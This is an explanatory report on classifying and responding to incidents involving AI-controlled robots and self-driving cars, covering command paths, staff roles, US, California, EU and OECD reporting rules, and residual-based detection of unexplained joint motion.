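# Incident classification and stop-first response for AI-controlled physical systems

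## What AI-controlled machines are and who responds when they go wrong

An AI-controlled physical system is a machine whose movements depend at least partly on a model that learned from data. Robot arms, humanoids, delivery robots and self-driving taxis can all be examples. Researchers often call the field embodied AI, which *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes as AI that learns through perception and action in the physical world. These machines can hit, crush or drop things, so the companies that run them need procedures, called incident response, for when one moves in a way that nobody can explain. Under a stop-first procedure, staff bring the machine to a safe condition before they look for the cause. Incident classification means judging how serious the event was.

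Most industrial robots still follow scripts or a human operating them remotely, according to the research group Epoch AI, but learned control has reached working factories. In November 2026, Google DeepMind reported that a humanoid robot running its Gemini Robotics 2.5 model had sorted parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) describes the work as a pilot. General-purpose language models can now control robots too, but the AI company Anthropic found that how well they do so depends heavily on how they are connected to the machine.

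Suppose a robot arm in a parts warehouse swings half a metre to the left and stops. A worker at the next bench steps back quickly enough to avoid it. The operator opens the arm's command log and finds no entry for the motion.

Several decisions follow, some within seconds. The operator has to stop the arm from moving again, in a way that doesn't create a new danger. Someone must decide whether to report the event, and to whom. Someone must also secure the scene and the data, judge how serious the event was, and set the conditions under which the arm may run again. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a research paper with no legal force, proposes much the same order: protect people and property, preserve evidence, find the technical and organisational causes, correct them, and test the correction before the machine returns to service.

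### From a learned model to a motor

The meaning of an empty log depends on where in the command path the log is recorded. The command path is the chain of software, networks and electronics that carries a decision to an actuator. An actuator is a part that turns a command into motion or force, such as a motor, brake or valve.

When a robot is asked to put a metal bracket in a tray, the request and a camera image go into a learned model. In many new robots this is a vision-language-action model, which turns images and text into robot actions. The model might output a target position and angle for the gripper, along with a command to close it. A planner then works out a trajectory that the joints can follow without hitting the bench. If no such trajectory exists, the software can reject the target. In one episode of *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026), a test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as a robot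 controller, the system rejected a requested hand position as unreachable and the model had to try others.

The controller, which usually runs much faster than the model, then compares the angle of each joint with the angle the trajectory requires and computes a correction. The motor drive, a unit of power electronics, converts that correction into current, which turns the motor. The encoder, a sensor on the joint, sends the new angle back to the controller while the cameras send a new image to the model, and the cycle repeats.

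Machines divide the work differently. Gemini Robotics 2.5 uses one model to follow the workflow and another to move the arms and hands, according to Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026). Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI* that a single model can also perform several of these functions, so some robots have no separate planner to inspect. The division also affects performance. The general-purpose models that Anthropic tested mostly failed when they controlled the joints directly, but they completed real tasks when they supervised a controller that others had already trained.

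Problems can start at any link. Many of their causes appear in either *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* or *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a chapter that OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator, wrote for its inspectors.

| Link | What it passes on | How a fault can enter | How a false command can enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Images, joint angles, forces | Drift, dropout, wrong timestamps | Spoofed signals |
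| Learned model | A target or a series of actions | A misread scene, or one unlike the training data | Malicious instructions in the request or in the scene |
| Planner | A trajectory | An out-of-date position estimate | An old request that an attacker replays |
| Controller | Joint commands | A software error or a missed deadline | A stolen account, or a second control device |
| Drive and actuator | Current, then motion | Electrical interference, a worn brake, a bad encoder | A signal sent straight to the drive |

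If the warehouse log records only what the planner sends, the arm could have moved without a logged command for several reasons. A slipped encoder would make the controller correct an error that does not exist, swinging the arm without a new trajectory. A worn brake could let a joint sag, or the logging software might have dropped an entry. A second sender might also have addressed the controller directly. That sender would be an unvalidated command source, meaning one whose identity, authority or freshness the system has not confirmed. Robot engineers try to exclude this last case with what OSHA calls a single point of control, where motion started from one source can come only from that source and no other source can override it.

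Finding one fault does not end the search, because the same failure can have different causes and several causes can combine. Gao and colleagues give the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The position estimate may be stale, the grasp unsuitable or the movement late, and the missed grasp looks the same in each case. *AUDITA* (2026) compiled 42 public records of robot accidents. In the accidents that involved several failures, all of them were needed to produce the harm, so repairing one fault may leave others in place.

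The safety circuit is independent of this chain. It takes input from emergency-stop buttons, gate switches, light curtains and position limits, and it cuts power to the drives or applies the brakes, so it can halt the arm whatever the model, planner and controller are sending. OSHA defines one part of this circuit, the limiting device, as a device that stops all robot motion independently of the control program and the application programs. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* calls for the same independence in force and collision protection, which the task model should not be able to override directly.

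The circuit reacts only to a broken light beam or an exceeded limit, and cannot check whether anyone authorised the movement. A slow, unauthorised swing inside the arm's permitted space would not exceed any limit. Separate devices can also share a power supply or a calibration, which makes them less independent than they appear on the wiring diagram.

### What a learned controller changes

With a conventional robot, an engineer can usually find the instruction that produced a movement. This is true even of the movements in complex programs that, OSHA warns, are so infrequent that workers do not expect them. A learned controller has no such instruction to find. Developers typically steer the robot through a task hundreds of times by remote control and train a model on the recordings, as an interviewee explains in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. The result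 is a very large set of numerical weights, and no single weight corresponds to "swing left".

Investigators have partial substitutes. Some models write notes as they act, and these can show that a model changed course after an unexpected result. But as *An Unexpected Robot Policy* acknowledges, the notes alone do not establish the mechanism behind the change. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes a monitor that reads the activity inside a policy's network and names what it detects, but this is still a research method, tested on benchmark tasks.

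A plain record of physical events looks more useful for now. In *Skeptic* (2026), an AI agent had to diagnose its own robot's failures. When the robot's hand stopped short of a bowl and closed in the air, the agent without an event log concluded that nothing could grasp the bowl. With a log showing that the hand had stopped against a surface on its way down, the agent tried again from a clear direction and completed the task. Adding only the log raised the success rate from 70.1% to 80.8%. The agent was diagnosing failed tasks, not dangerous motion, so this figure should not be applied to accident investigation, but a hurried engineer could make the same mistake as the agent.

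When a robot keeps learning from its users, a harder question is who taught it the behaviour. *Who Taught the Robot That?* (2026) tested whether an operator could use the log to rank six users by their influence on a robot's behaviour. The main method removed each user's corrections in turn and retrained the policy. Its rankings had a mean correlation of only 0.25 to 0.32 with the true order, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Counting each user's corrections did about as well.

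Running the scene again may not explain the incident either. A robot's actions change what its sensors pick up next, so a small difference in timing or lighting can grow into a different movement. Some models also choose actions partly at random. If the warehouse arm now repeats its task a hundred times without a swing, the operator has learned that the swing is uncommon under those conditions, but not what caused it.

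A worn brake affects one arm, but a behaviour that comes from the model's weights may be present in every machine with the same software version. NVIDIA reports that Skild AI, which builds a single model for many kinds of robot, has more than 60 deployment partnerships. An unexplained swing in one warehouse can therefore be a reason to consider a stand-down, meaning a halt to a whole fleet or activity. The decision also depends on the type of robot body, because braking distance, reach and safe force all vary with it. The same weights could produce a harmless twitch in a small arm and a serious blow from a large one.

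### Hazard, near miss, incident and safe state

A hazard is a possible source of harm, and it exists before anything has happened. An arm held up by hydraulic pressure is a hazard because it could fall on someone if a line ruptured.

An incident is an event in which a machine departs from normal or expected operation and causes, or could have caused, harm. OSHA describes one in which a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. Once clean, the sensor signalled the robot to resume, and the robot struck the worker. The robot was following its program, and the problem was the safeguarding and the way the work was organised.

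A near miss is an incident that caused no harm but could have done so under slightly different circumstances, like the swing in the warehouse. In practice, a single event can involve both a near miss and actual harm. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunction Causes Equipment Damage and Safety Scare During Testing* (2025), an entry in the intergovernmental organisation's AI-incident monitor, describes a humanoid that thrashed about, damaging equipment and nearly injuring technicians. The monitor labelled the whole event an incident, and an AI system wrote the published reason for the label. An incident's severity level, meaning how bad it is, is a separate judgement.

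The safe state is the condition in which a particular machine poses the least danger. For a fixed arm with an empty gripper, that usually means standing still with the power off. A balancing humanoid may fall if it loses power, and a robot holding a hot object may first have to put it down. These differences are one reason engineers distinguish several stop categories. The *ABM operations manual*, part of an unofficial online compilation of procedures attributed to Skild, tells staff to pause or stop the robot whenever they are uncertain about control or safety, and to keep it paused or stopped until they resolve the uncertainty. This rule is attributed to one company and suits robots that can safely stand or sit.

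### Who responds

Four roles recur, though their titles vary. The on-site operator is the person beside the machine. Skild's *Communications*, from the same compilation, makes this person responsible for physical safety, emergency intervention and judging what is happening around the robot. It states that remote monitoring is no substitute at the current stage of autonomy. The remote operator runs the route, watches the robot's position and alerts, and documents problems. Under Skild's *Incident response*, the on-site operator intervenes physically when something goes wrong, and the remote operator files the report. If the remote operator loses the connection, the on-site operator must act without waiting for it to return.

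Waymo's *Advice, not control* explains that the robotaxi company's remote assistants answer questions from a car's software but do not drive or continuously monitor the cars. The software may use or reject their answers. A separate Event Response Team handles the aftermath of collisions. About 70 assistants, including that team, were on duty worldwide at any one time in February 2026.

In *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, the vehicle-safety engineer Phil Koopman disputes the industry's conclusion from such arrangements that assistants bear no responsibility for safety. Koopman argues that if a person's answer about the colour of a traffic light changes what the car does, that person has made a safety decision. This view is more practical for incident response, however the courts assign liability. An answer that can alter a movement is an input to the command path, and an investigator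 without a record of it may blame the model for a human mistake.

The incident lead manages the whole event, from the first alert until the cause is known. Rhoda AI's *Fleet Response Engineer* (2026), a job advertisement from a robot maker, describes almost exactly this work. The job also includes restoring operation quickly and keeping as many robots running as possible, which is a reason to involve a second person in the decision to restart. At Boston Dynamics, a "Robot Captain" handles technical triage for the Atlas humanoid fleet, according to Hirebase's *Fleet Operations Robot Captain*.

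That second person is often the architect, the engineer responsible for the design of the whole system, who judges what an incident reveals about it. An encoder fault may need a new part, but a swing that begins in the model may mean that the safety limits were wrong from the start. The British company Humanoid uses the title *Principal Safety Architect / Technical Lead*. OpenAI's *Lead Safety Engineer, Robotics* is a similar role, and 1X, another humanoid maker, advertises a functional-safety post with influence over both robot architecture and readiness for deployment. Job advertisements show what a company wants someone to do, but they are weaker evidence of who can actually halt a fleet.

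The Robot Report, a trade publication, observes that the new jobs in robot operations do not fit neatly into traditional job categories, and in a small company one person may hold several of the four roles. Koopman lists six roles (operating, supervising, deciding, responding, standing by and maintaining), each with an on-site and a remote version. The number of roles matters less than whether everyone knows who has control at a given moment. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends recording every transfer of authority, including whether the recipient actually took over, because when shared control is vaguely defined, each party may expect the other to act.

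## Deciding which events must be reported

A reportable incident is an event that a law or company rule requires someone to report, whether or not it hurt anyone. Most reporting laws apply only after a collision or an injury, so if a warehouse arm swings unexpectedly but hits nothing, its operator probably has no legal duty to report it. The only record may be one that the company's own rules require.

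### How an operator writes the list

Under the incident procedure attributed to Skild, staff report any of the following:

- The robot loses track of its position while navigating.
- The camera stream is unavailable.
- The robot's performance data is unavailable.
- The robot does not respond to remote control.
- The robot fails to reach a waypoint on its route.
- The robot crashes because it has overheated.
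- The robot crashes because its battery is low.
- Someone on site has to intervene physically, which includes any use of the emergency stop.
- The robot collides with something, falls, shows a hardware anomaly or behaves unexpectedly.

The list comes from the unofficial compilation, which cites internal manuals. Public accounts confirm the deployment it describes. ABM (2026), a facilities company, announced a robot-dog pilot in Terminal B of New York's LaGuardia Airport, and CleanLink's *How An Airport Partnership Uses Autonomous Cleaning Robotics* names Skild as ABM's partner for the robot. According to AviationPros' *Meet the new robot dog patrolling LaGuardia Airport*, the robot's job is to monitor air quality. These accounts do not show who compiled the procedures or how closely staff follow them.

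Most of the items describe something an operator can observe without knowing the cause. For example, an operator doesn't have to decide whether a lost camera stream was dangerous before reporting it. The item on physical intervention is especially practical because a person's own action triggers the report. "Unexpected behavior" is harder to apply, because an operator who has watched a robot drift left every night for a month may come to expect the drift.

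Staff must report these events even when the problem resolves itself. This rule is sensible for machines that move, because a robot that loses track of its position for five seconds may steer by a wrong estimate during that time. A loose cable can also cause several brief faults before it fails completely. The compilation describes the list as "broad on purpose", and its instruction for operators who are unsure whether an event counts is "Default to report".

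Each report gives the time, the place (down to a nearby landmark), what the robot was doing, the symptoms and any alerts, what staff did about them and whether it worked. It also covers the surroundings, such as crowd density, and whether the robot was running autonomously or under remote control. Knowing the control mode helps narrow down which part of the command path to examine first after an unexplained movement. The required fields do not include the source of the robot's last command, so an operator worried about unvalidated command sources would need to add that field.

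The remote operator takes notes during the event and submits the form once it is over, because reports filed during an incident tend to lack detail. If the same problem keeps returning, the new report must say so and give the dates of the earlier ones. A message in the team's chat channel does not count as a report. The four-legged GO2 and another robot, the Vega, have separate forms, so if both ran the same model, a shared fault could appear as a few unrelated entries in each.

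### The costs of a broad list and a narrow one

A narrow list of reportable events misses minor events that may precede a serious one. If staff reported only collisions, five unexpected but harmless swings by robot arms in five warehouses would go unrecorded, and nobody would notice that the arms ran the same software version.

A broad list of reportable events takes up staff time. *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, estimates two hours for each legally required crash report: an hour for an engineer and 20 minutes each for an engineering manager, a lawyer and an information manager. An internal form should be much quicker, but the number of forms grows with the fleet. If 50 robots each lose their position twice in a shift and each form takes five minutes, staff would spend more than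 eight hours per shift reporting that one type of event. They may start copying the previous entry, and the engineers who receive the forms may stop reading them carefully.

The LaGuardia pilot can probably keep up with its list of reportable events. Skild AI's *LGA — Overrides* describes a data-collection stage in which an operator stays within arm's reach of the robot from 9 p.m. to 3 a.m. A larger fleet with fewer attendants could have software log routine events, such as lost positions and missing camera streams, and keep the written form for physical interventions and unexpected movement.

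NHTSA has moved towards requiring fewer reports. After reviewing thousands of them since 2021, it concluded that reports of minor "fender benders" were less likely to contain information it could act on. That is a reasonable position for a regulator that receives a short summary and has to decide whether to investigate. It is a weaker argument for an operator to narrow its own internal list of reportable events, because the operator has access to the machine, its logs and the people who saw the event.

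Either kind of list can lead people to conceal events. If every report brings blame or takes a robot out of service, staff have a reason not to file one. If only serious events count, managers have a reason to argue that an event wasn't serious. The procedure attributed to Skild reduces the first problem by making routine reports less disruptive. After a lost position or a missed waypoint, the robot may resume work once the issue is resolved, but a collision, a fall or visible damage keeps it out of use until someone clears it.

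Objective thresholds help with the second problem. NHTSA defended its definition of a crash partly by arguing that it leaves companies fewer subjective judgements to make. The agency also compares the reports it receives with police reports, news coverage and consumer complaints. But a company can still file on time and leave out the most important facts, as Cruise did after its robotaxi crash of October 2023.

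### The federal crash order

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the main US reporting duty for automated vehicles and legally binds the companies it names. It took effect on 16 June 2025 and lasts until April 2028. The order covers vehicles made primarily for public roads, so it doesn't apply to the warehouse arm or an indoor robot dog.

The order treats two kinds of automation differently. An automated driving system (Levels 3 to 5 on the industry's scale) can do all the driving, at least under some conditions. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed at the same time, but a human driver must stay fully engaged.

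For either kind, a crash must occur on a publicly accessible road in the United States to be reportable. NHTSA defines a crash as a physical impact with another road user or with property that results, or allegedly results, in damage, injury or death. The automation must also have been active at some point from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. A company is therefore not exempt from reporting if the software handed control to the driver two seconds before impact. An attempt to switch the automation on also counts, even if the system rejected it.

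The company must report within five calendar days if the crash has any of these results:

- Someone dies.
- Someone goes to a hospital for medical treatment.
- A vehicle strikes a vulnerable road user, which means anyone who is not inside a motor vehicle with more than three wheels.
- An airbag deploys.
- A vehicle needs a tow, if the reporting company's vehicle has an automated driving system.

Less serious crashes go into a monthly report, due on the 15th of the following month. This requirement applies only to automated driving systems. The company must report a crash if it expects the property damage to exceed $1,000. Below that amount, it must report only if no other vehicle was involved or its vehicle struck another vehicle or an object, such as a bollard. It therefore usually does not have to report a scratch that another car leaves on its parked robotaxi.

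A vehicle can also be involved in a crash without touching anything. If a robotaxi swerves and another driver hits a lamp post while avoiding it, the robotaxi counts as involved because its steering contributed to the crash, and it would count even if that contribution were only alleged.

The five days run from when the company has notice, and a weekend does not extend them. NHTSA defines notice as information from any internal or external source, in any form, whether or not the company has verified it, so a remote operator's spoken remark to a supervisor could count. Internal reports should therefore go the same day to whoever files the legal ones. If the company later learns something materially new about a five-day report, it must file an update by the 15th of the following month. Late, incomplete or untruthful reporting can cost up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about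 $139 million for a related series of violations.

In a notice scheduled for publication on 26 May 2026, NHTSA considered 14 public comments and kept the order, including its reporting thresholds, in its current form. It kept the 30-second window to allow for the time a handover takes and for drivers' confusion about which mode the car is in. It declined to require reports of near misses, or of successful automated interventions without an impact, because these reports would add to companies' workload. The agency plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation and has said it will reconsider the 30-second window as part of that work.

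NHTSA expects about 9,574 reports a year under the present rules, including updates. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* describes mandatory incident reporting as essential to the agency's safety work. But the system does not routinely record events in which a car behaved strangely without hitting anything.

### California's rules of April 2026

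On 28 April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted rules that also require companies to report certain events that don't involve a collision. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists these events as system failures, vehicle immobilizations and hard braking.

California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure", or system failure, as a malfunction that prevents the automated driving system from reliably doing its part of the driving on a sustained basis. The malfunction can be in the driving system or elsewhere in the vehicle, and degraded performance is enough to qualify.

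The reporting duty is much narrower than this definition. A company testing with a driver must report a system failure only if the driver took over in response to it, whether to continue driving or to bring the car to a minimal risk condition. The company cannot leave out an event even if a simulation predicts the car would have been fine. Each report gives the time, location and underlying cause in language a non-technical person can understand.

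A vehicle immobilization occurs when a car operating without a driver stops in an active travel lane of a public road, cannot continue driving itself, and someone has to retrieve it or drive it, either at the scene or remotely. A car that pauses for a minute and then continues by itself does not count. The boundary is less clear when a remote assistant gets the car moving, because California DMV's *Vehicle Immobilizations Reporting Template* lists a remote assistant's command as a way to remove an immobilized car. The form also has codes for a car that blocks an emergency vehicle or a fire station, stops on rail tracks or interferes with an active emergency. Another code covers several cars from the same company blocking a lane within 50 metres of each other, which could be an early sign of a fault across the fleet.

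Braking counts as a hard-braking event only if the car loses at least 3 metres per second of speed (about 7 miles per hour) while braking at more than 5 metres per second squared (about half the acceleration of gravity) for at least half a second. A brief touch of the brakes therefore does not count. The car must also be driving itself on a public road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or higher. The company also reports what the system perceived before it braked, and one possible answer is "no recognized object". A public authority can therefore have a record of unexplained braking even if nothing happened afterwards.

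The duties depend on the permit. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* sets out the rules for vehicles that have finished testing.

| Event | Testing with a driver | Testing without a driver | After deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | Copy of the federal report, by the federal deadline | Same | Same |
| System failure | Monthly, if the driver took over | No routine report | Quarterly for Level 3, if the user took over |
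| Immobilization | No routine report | Monthly | Quarterly for Levels 4 and 5 |
| Hard braking | Monthly | Monthly | No routine report |

A company that applies to deploy its vehicles must report its hard-braking events from the previous 12 months, but its regular braking reports end once the vehicles are in service. These reports seem more useful for detecting rare faults after deployment, since a deployed fleet will usually drive many more miles than a test fleet.

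California also requires a company to state, for each kind of event that a permit covers, if none occurred in the reporting period. NHTSA has dropped its version of this requirement to save work. A statement that nothing happened takes little time to write, and it makes concealment riskier because the company has made a claim that someone can disprove.

Police can also trigger a report. Since 1 July 2026, an officer who sees a self-driving car commit an apparent traffic violation may issue a notice of noncompliance. The company must send the notice to the department within 72 hours of receiving it, or 24 hours if the officer marks it for priority review because the driving appeared dangerous.

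Reports of system failures, immobilizations and hard braking during testing became mandatory 120 days after the rules took effect. For deployed vehicles, reports are due quarterly, starting with the first full quarter. Inside Global Tech, a law-firm blog, notes that the rules overlap with the federal order and that opponents have promised to challenge or overturn them. If the federal government rescinds its order, California will still require crash reports on the June 2025 terms.

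### Workplace injuries and the EU AI Act

OSHA sets the reporting deadlines for US warehouses and factories. An employer must report a work-related death within eight hours of learning of it, and an in-patient hospital admission, an amputation or the loss of an eye within 24 hours. A death must be reported only if it occurs within 30 days of the incident, and the other outcomes only if they occur within 24 hours of it. Many employers must also record less serious injuries in their own logs, such as those that need more than first aid. None of these rules requires an employer to report that a robot narrowly missed someone.

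The European Union's AI Act has a separate duty for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. Under Article 73, the provider, meaning the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name, must report serious incidents to the national authority. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious harm to property or the environment
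- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights

The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link with the AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and normally no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The deadline is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later. Under Article 26, a company that only uses the system must immediately inform the provider and then the authorities.

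Article 73 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, so its practical effect depends on when the high-risk rules apply. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone those rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The negotiators also disagreed about how the Act should treat machinery, so a robot maker should check the final text before relying on either date. Road vehicles are largely outside Article 73, because the Act leaves them to the EU's vehicle-approval laws.

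### Incident or hazard

Public databases of AI failures use a different threshold. Under the OECD's 2024 definitions, an AI incident is an event in which an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm, including harm to property. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The warehouse swing, a near miss in machine-safety terms, would be an AI hazard.

The thrashing humanoid described earlier shows how easily incidents and hazards can be confused. The event meets the definition of an incident because the malfunction damaged equipment, including the crane that held the robot. But the AI-generated explanation in OECD's monitor justifies the incident label mainly by the danger to the technicians, treating the near miss as a "realized risk" and therefore more than a hazard.

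By that reasoning, almost any near miss would be an incident, and few events would be left in the hazard category. According to the monitor, its entries do not represent the OECD's official views. Anyone who counts robot incidents from such a database should read the entries, because the label alone is not enough to tell whether anything was harmed.

### One harmless swerve under every rule

Suppose a deployed Level 4 robotaxi is driving in California on a road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit. It moves a metre into the empty next lane and then returns. It does not brake hard, no one is hurt, and the log contains no explanation.

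| Rule | Must someone report the swerve? | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A broad internal list | Yes, as unexpected behaviour | Nothing: the event already counts |
| Federal five-day report | No | A crash that injures a cyclist, for example |
| Federal monthly report | No | A scratch on a bollard |
| California system failure | No | A malfunction that makes a test driver or Level 3 user take over |
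| California immobilization | No | The car stops in the lane and someone has to retrieve it |
| California hard braking | No | Braking above the threshold, during testing |
| California police notice | No | An officer sees a violation and issues a notice |
| US workplace reporting | No | A worker's death or severe injury, in circumstances that OSHA covers |
| EU Article 73 | No | Serious harm caused by a high-risk system within the article's scope |
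| OECD definitions | No duty to report; the event may be a hazard | Actual harm would make it an incident |

Only the internal list requires a report of the swerve. California's rules come closest of the others, but they cover sudden braking, not sudden steering. If the same unexplained fault had acted on the brakes during testing, the company might have had to report it. The result for the warehouse arm would be much the same as for the swerve, except that the road rules would not apply.

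California's DMV may still request information about the swerve after a credible report from the public or on a publicly accessible platform, so a passenger's video could be enough. The DMV can then ask the company to identify every incident of the same type and the software version involved, which a company that recorded only its crashes would struggle to do.

Manufacturers must also notify the federal agency of safety-related defects, whether or not a crash has occurred. For deployed vehicles, the California DMV requires a copy of that notification on the same day. A manufacturer is unlikely to identify a defect from an event such as a swerve if nobody recorded it.

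For AI-controlled machines, even a list as broad as the one attributed to Skild needs a few additions. "Unexpected behavior" covers an arm that moves without a command, but it does not clearly cover a command from an unknown sender that the controller refuses, since the robot then behaves as it should. An operator could add any command that staff cannot trace, whether or not the machine obeyed it, and any gap in the command log while the machine had power. Software can do some of the checking for these events, but the list should make clear that a person must report what the software finds.

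## Detecting unexplained motion and commands from unverified sources

Unexplained actuator behaviour is motion or force that no valid command accounts for, or a failure to move when a valid command required it. Software can detect this by comparing what each joint did with the command it received. It can also detect an unvalidated command source by checking each command against rules about who may send it and when.

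### Measuring the gap between command and motion

The residual is the measured position, speed or torque (turning force) minus the commanded value. If the command for a joint is 40 degrees and its encoder reads 43, the residual is 3 degrees. The monitor raises an alarm when the residual stays beyond a threshold for a set number of consecutive samples, a requirement known as a persistence rule.

The threshold is necessary because sensor noise and small errors in the robot's model make the residual nonzero even in normal motion. *Proprioceptive Robot Collision Detection through Gaussian Process Regression* (2019) sets the threshold by cross-validation, testing values on separate sets of recordings to limit both false alarms and missed collisions.

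Suppose the noise on a healthy joint is Gaussian, and engineers set the threshold at three standard deviations in either direction. The noise will exceed the threshold 0.27% of the time. At 1,000 samples a second, that is about 2.7 false alarms a second per joint, or 16 a second for an arm with six joints.

Requiring five consecutive readings to exceed the threshold nearly eliminates false alarms. If the errors are independent, the chance of five in a row is 0.0027 to the fifth power, or about 1.4 in 10 trillion, which means one false alarm per joint every 220 years. The rule delays detection by 5 milliseconds, during which a gripper moving at 1 metre per second travels 5 millimetres. Raising the threshold to five sigma without requiring consecutive readings would work less well, because each joint would still give a false alarm about every half hour.

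The 5-millisecond figure applies only to deviations well above the threshold. With the same noise, a real deviation of five sigma has an 89% chance of triggering the alarm within the first five samples, while a deviation of exactly three sigma has about a 3% chance.

### Why real errors are often not independent

Many errors in a robot's model last much longer than 5 milliseconds. If the warehouse arm picks up a part 2 kilograms heavier than the weight in its controller's model, the torque residual shifts for as long as the arm holds the part. Five consecutive samples then provide little more evidence than one. Van Dam, Tulbure and colleagues (2022), in *Collision detection and identification for a legged manipulator*, note that modelling errors tend to change slowly and with the robot's posture.

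If 0.27% of samples in the same example still exceeded the threshold, but each exceedance had a 90% chance of being followed by another, the five-sample rule would give a false alarm about every six seconds instead of every 220 years.

Van Dam and colleagues handled slow errors with a band-pass filter, which removes the slowly changing part of a signal along with its fastest noise. They tested it with 416 collisions on a four-legged robot carrying an arm, including some with a load that the robot's model did not include. The filter suits collisions because they are sudden, but it could hide a joint that sags slowly on a worn brake, so an operator who uses one should also monitor the unfiltered position.

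Collision detectors often estimate outside forces with a momentum observer. The observer adds up the torques it can account for, such as those from the motors and gravity, and predicts the robot's momentum. It compares this prediction with the momentum calculated from the measured speed. For a single joint, the resulting residual r follows this equation:

rate of change of r = K × (outside torque − r)

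When nothing touches the robot, r stays near zero. After a sudden, steady push, r approaches the outside torque at a rate set by the gain K. If K is 50 per second, r reaches 63% of that torque in 20 milliseconds. *Fast Contact Detection via Fusion of Joint and Inertial Sensors* (2025) explains that a high gain amplifies noise and can cause false alarms, while a low gain delays detection and can miss contacts. Errors can also build up in the observer's running total, so *A Modal-Space Formulation for Momentum Observer Contact Estimation* (2025) limits how far back the total goes.

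In practice, the delay can be much longer than the persistence rule suggests. Van Dam and colleagues compared six ways of estimating outside force on their robot and found delays of 159 to 185 milliseconds. An alarm also may not reveal where the contact occurred. *Contact Sensing via Joint Torque Sensors and a Force/Torque Sensor* (2025) points out that a contact on a two-joint limb moving in a plane has three unknowns (two force components and a position), but the joints supply only two torque measurements.

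### Which command to compare with

A residual, the difference between commanded and measured motion, depends on where in the command path the monitor reads the command. For the warehouse arm, the monitor could read the planner's trajectory or the controller's joint command, and comparing the measured motion with both narrows down the cause of the swing.

| Cause of the swing | Gap from the planner's trajectory | Gap from the controller's joint command |
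|---|---|---|
| The logging software dropped an entry | Small | Small |
| The encoder slipped | Brief jump, then small | Brief jump, then small |
| A second sender addressed the controller | Large | Small |
| A second sender addressed the drive | Large | Large |
| A joint sagged on a worn brake | Grows | Grows |
| The model chose a senseless target | Small | Small |

The slipped encoder is especially hard to detect because the residual returns to zero while the arm is in the wrong place. A second encoder or an outside camera would show the error. Detecting the sagging joint requires a monitor that keeps running when the drives are off.

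Position is also a poor signal to monitor for some learned walking controllers. These controllers set targets that the joint will not reach, because the gap between the target and actual positions determines how hard the motor pushes. A monitor for such a robot should use torque, or compare the joint's motion with its expected response.

### When the residual is zero

The last row of the table describes the main blind spot of residual monitoring. A learned controller can issue a valid command that makes no sense in the situation, and the motors may carry it out perfectly. Residual monitoring can't detect this error because the residual measures only how closely the machine followed the command.

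OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) records an accident that a check for unexplained motion would probably have missed. The small humanoid kicked an engineer while copying a person's movements. If it was copying accurately, the residual between commanded and actual motion would have given no warning, because the danger came from someone standing within reach of the kick.

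Quanta Magazine's *Why do humanoid robots still struggle with the small stuff* (2026) describes how developers have replaced many of the equations that once governed a humanoid's movements with neural networks that learn to coordinate the whole body in simulation. A monitor can still calculate the torque a given movement needs, but it has no simple formula for which movement the robot should make.

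Joint residuals can also miss a robot's failure to move. At a 400-metre heat in Beijing in August 2026, one humanoid stood at the start until its two rivals had completed the lap, according to 极目新闻's *机器人运动会上演花式摔倒* (2026), a Chinese news report from the track. The reporter guessed that it had not heard the gun. If so, the joints received no command to run, and their residuals would have stayed at zero. Only a check on the task, such as a time limit for leaving the start line, would detect this.

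### Limits outside the model

When the residual is zero, the remaining protection comes from limits that the model cannot change. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot safety, recommends checking each proposed action against physical constraints and adding hardware safeguards that can block it. The survey notes that a filter for harmful language does not establish whether a movement is safe, since a harmless-sounding instruction can still lead to a dangerous movement.

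The most common limits cover speed, force and workspace (the region the machine may enter). A workspace limit has to allow for stopping distance, so the machine's speed must not exceed the square root of 2 × deceleration × remaining distance. For example, an arm that can slow down at 5 metres per second squared can safely travel at 1 metre per second when it is 10 centimetres from the boundary, but only at half that speed when it is 2.5 centimetres away. Any delay in reacting requires an extra margin. A delay of 50 milliseconds at 1 metre per second adds 5 centimetres.

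For force, Feng and colleagues point to ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work beside people. It lists how much force, pressure and energy each part of the body can tolerate in a contact, so the limit depends on which part the robot could hit.

When a command exceeds a limit, the safety device should slow all the joints together or refuse the whole command. If it slows only one joint, the gripper departs from its planned path and may hit something the plan avoided.

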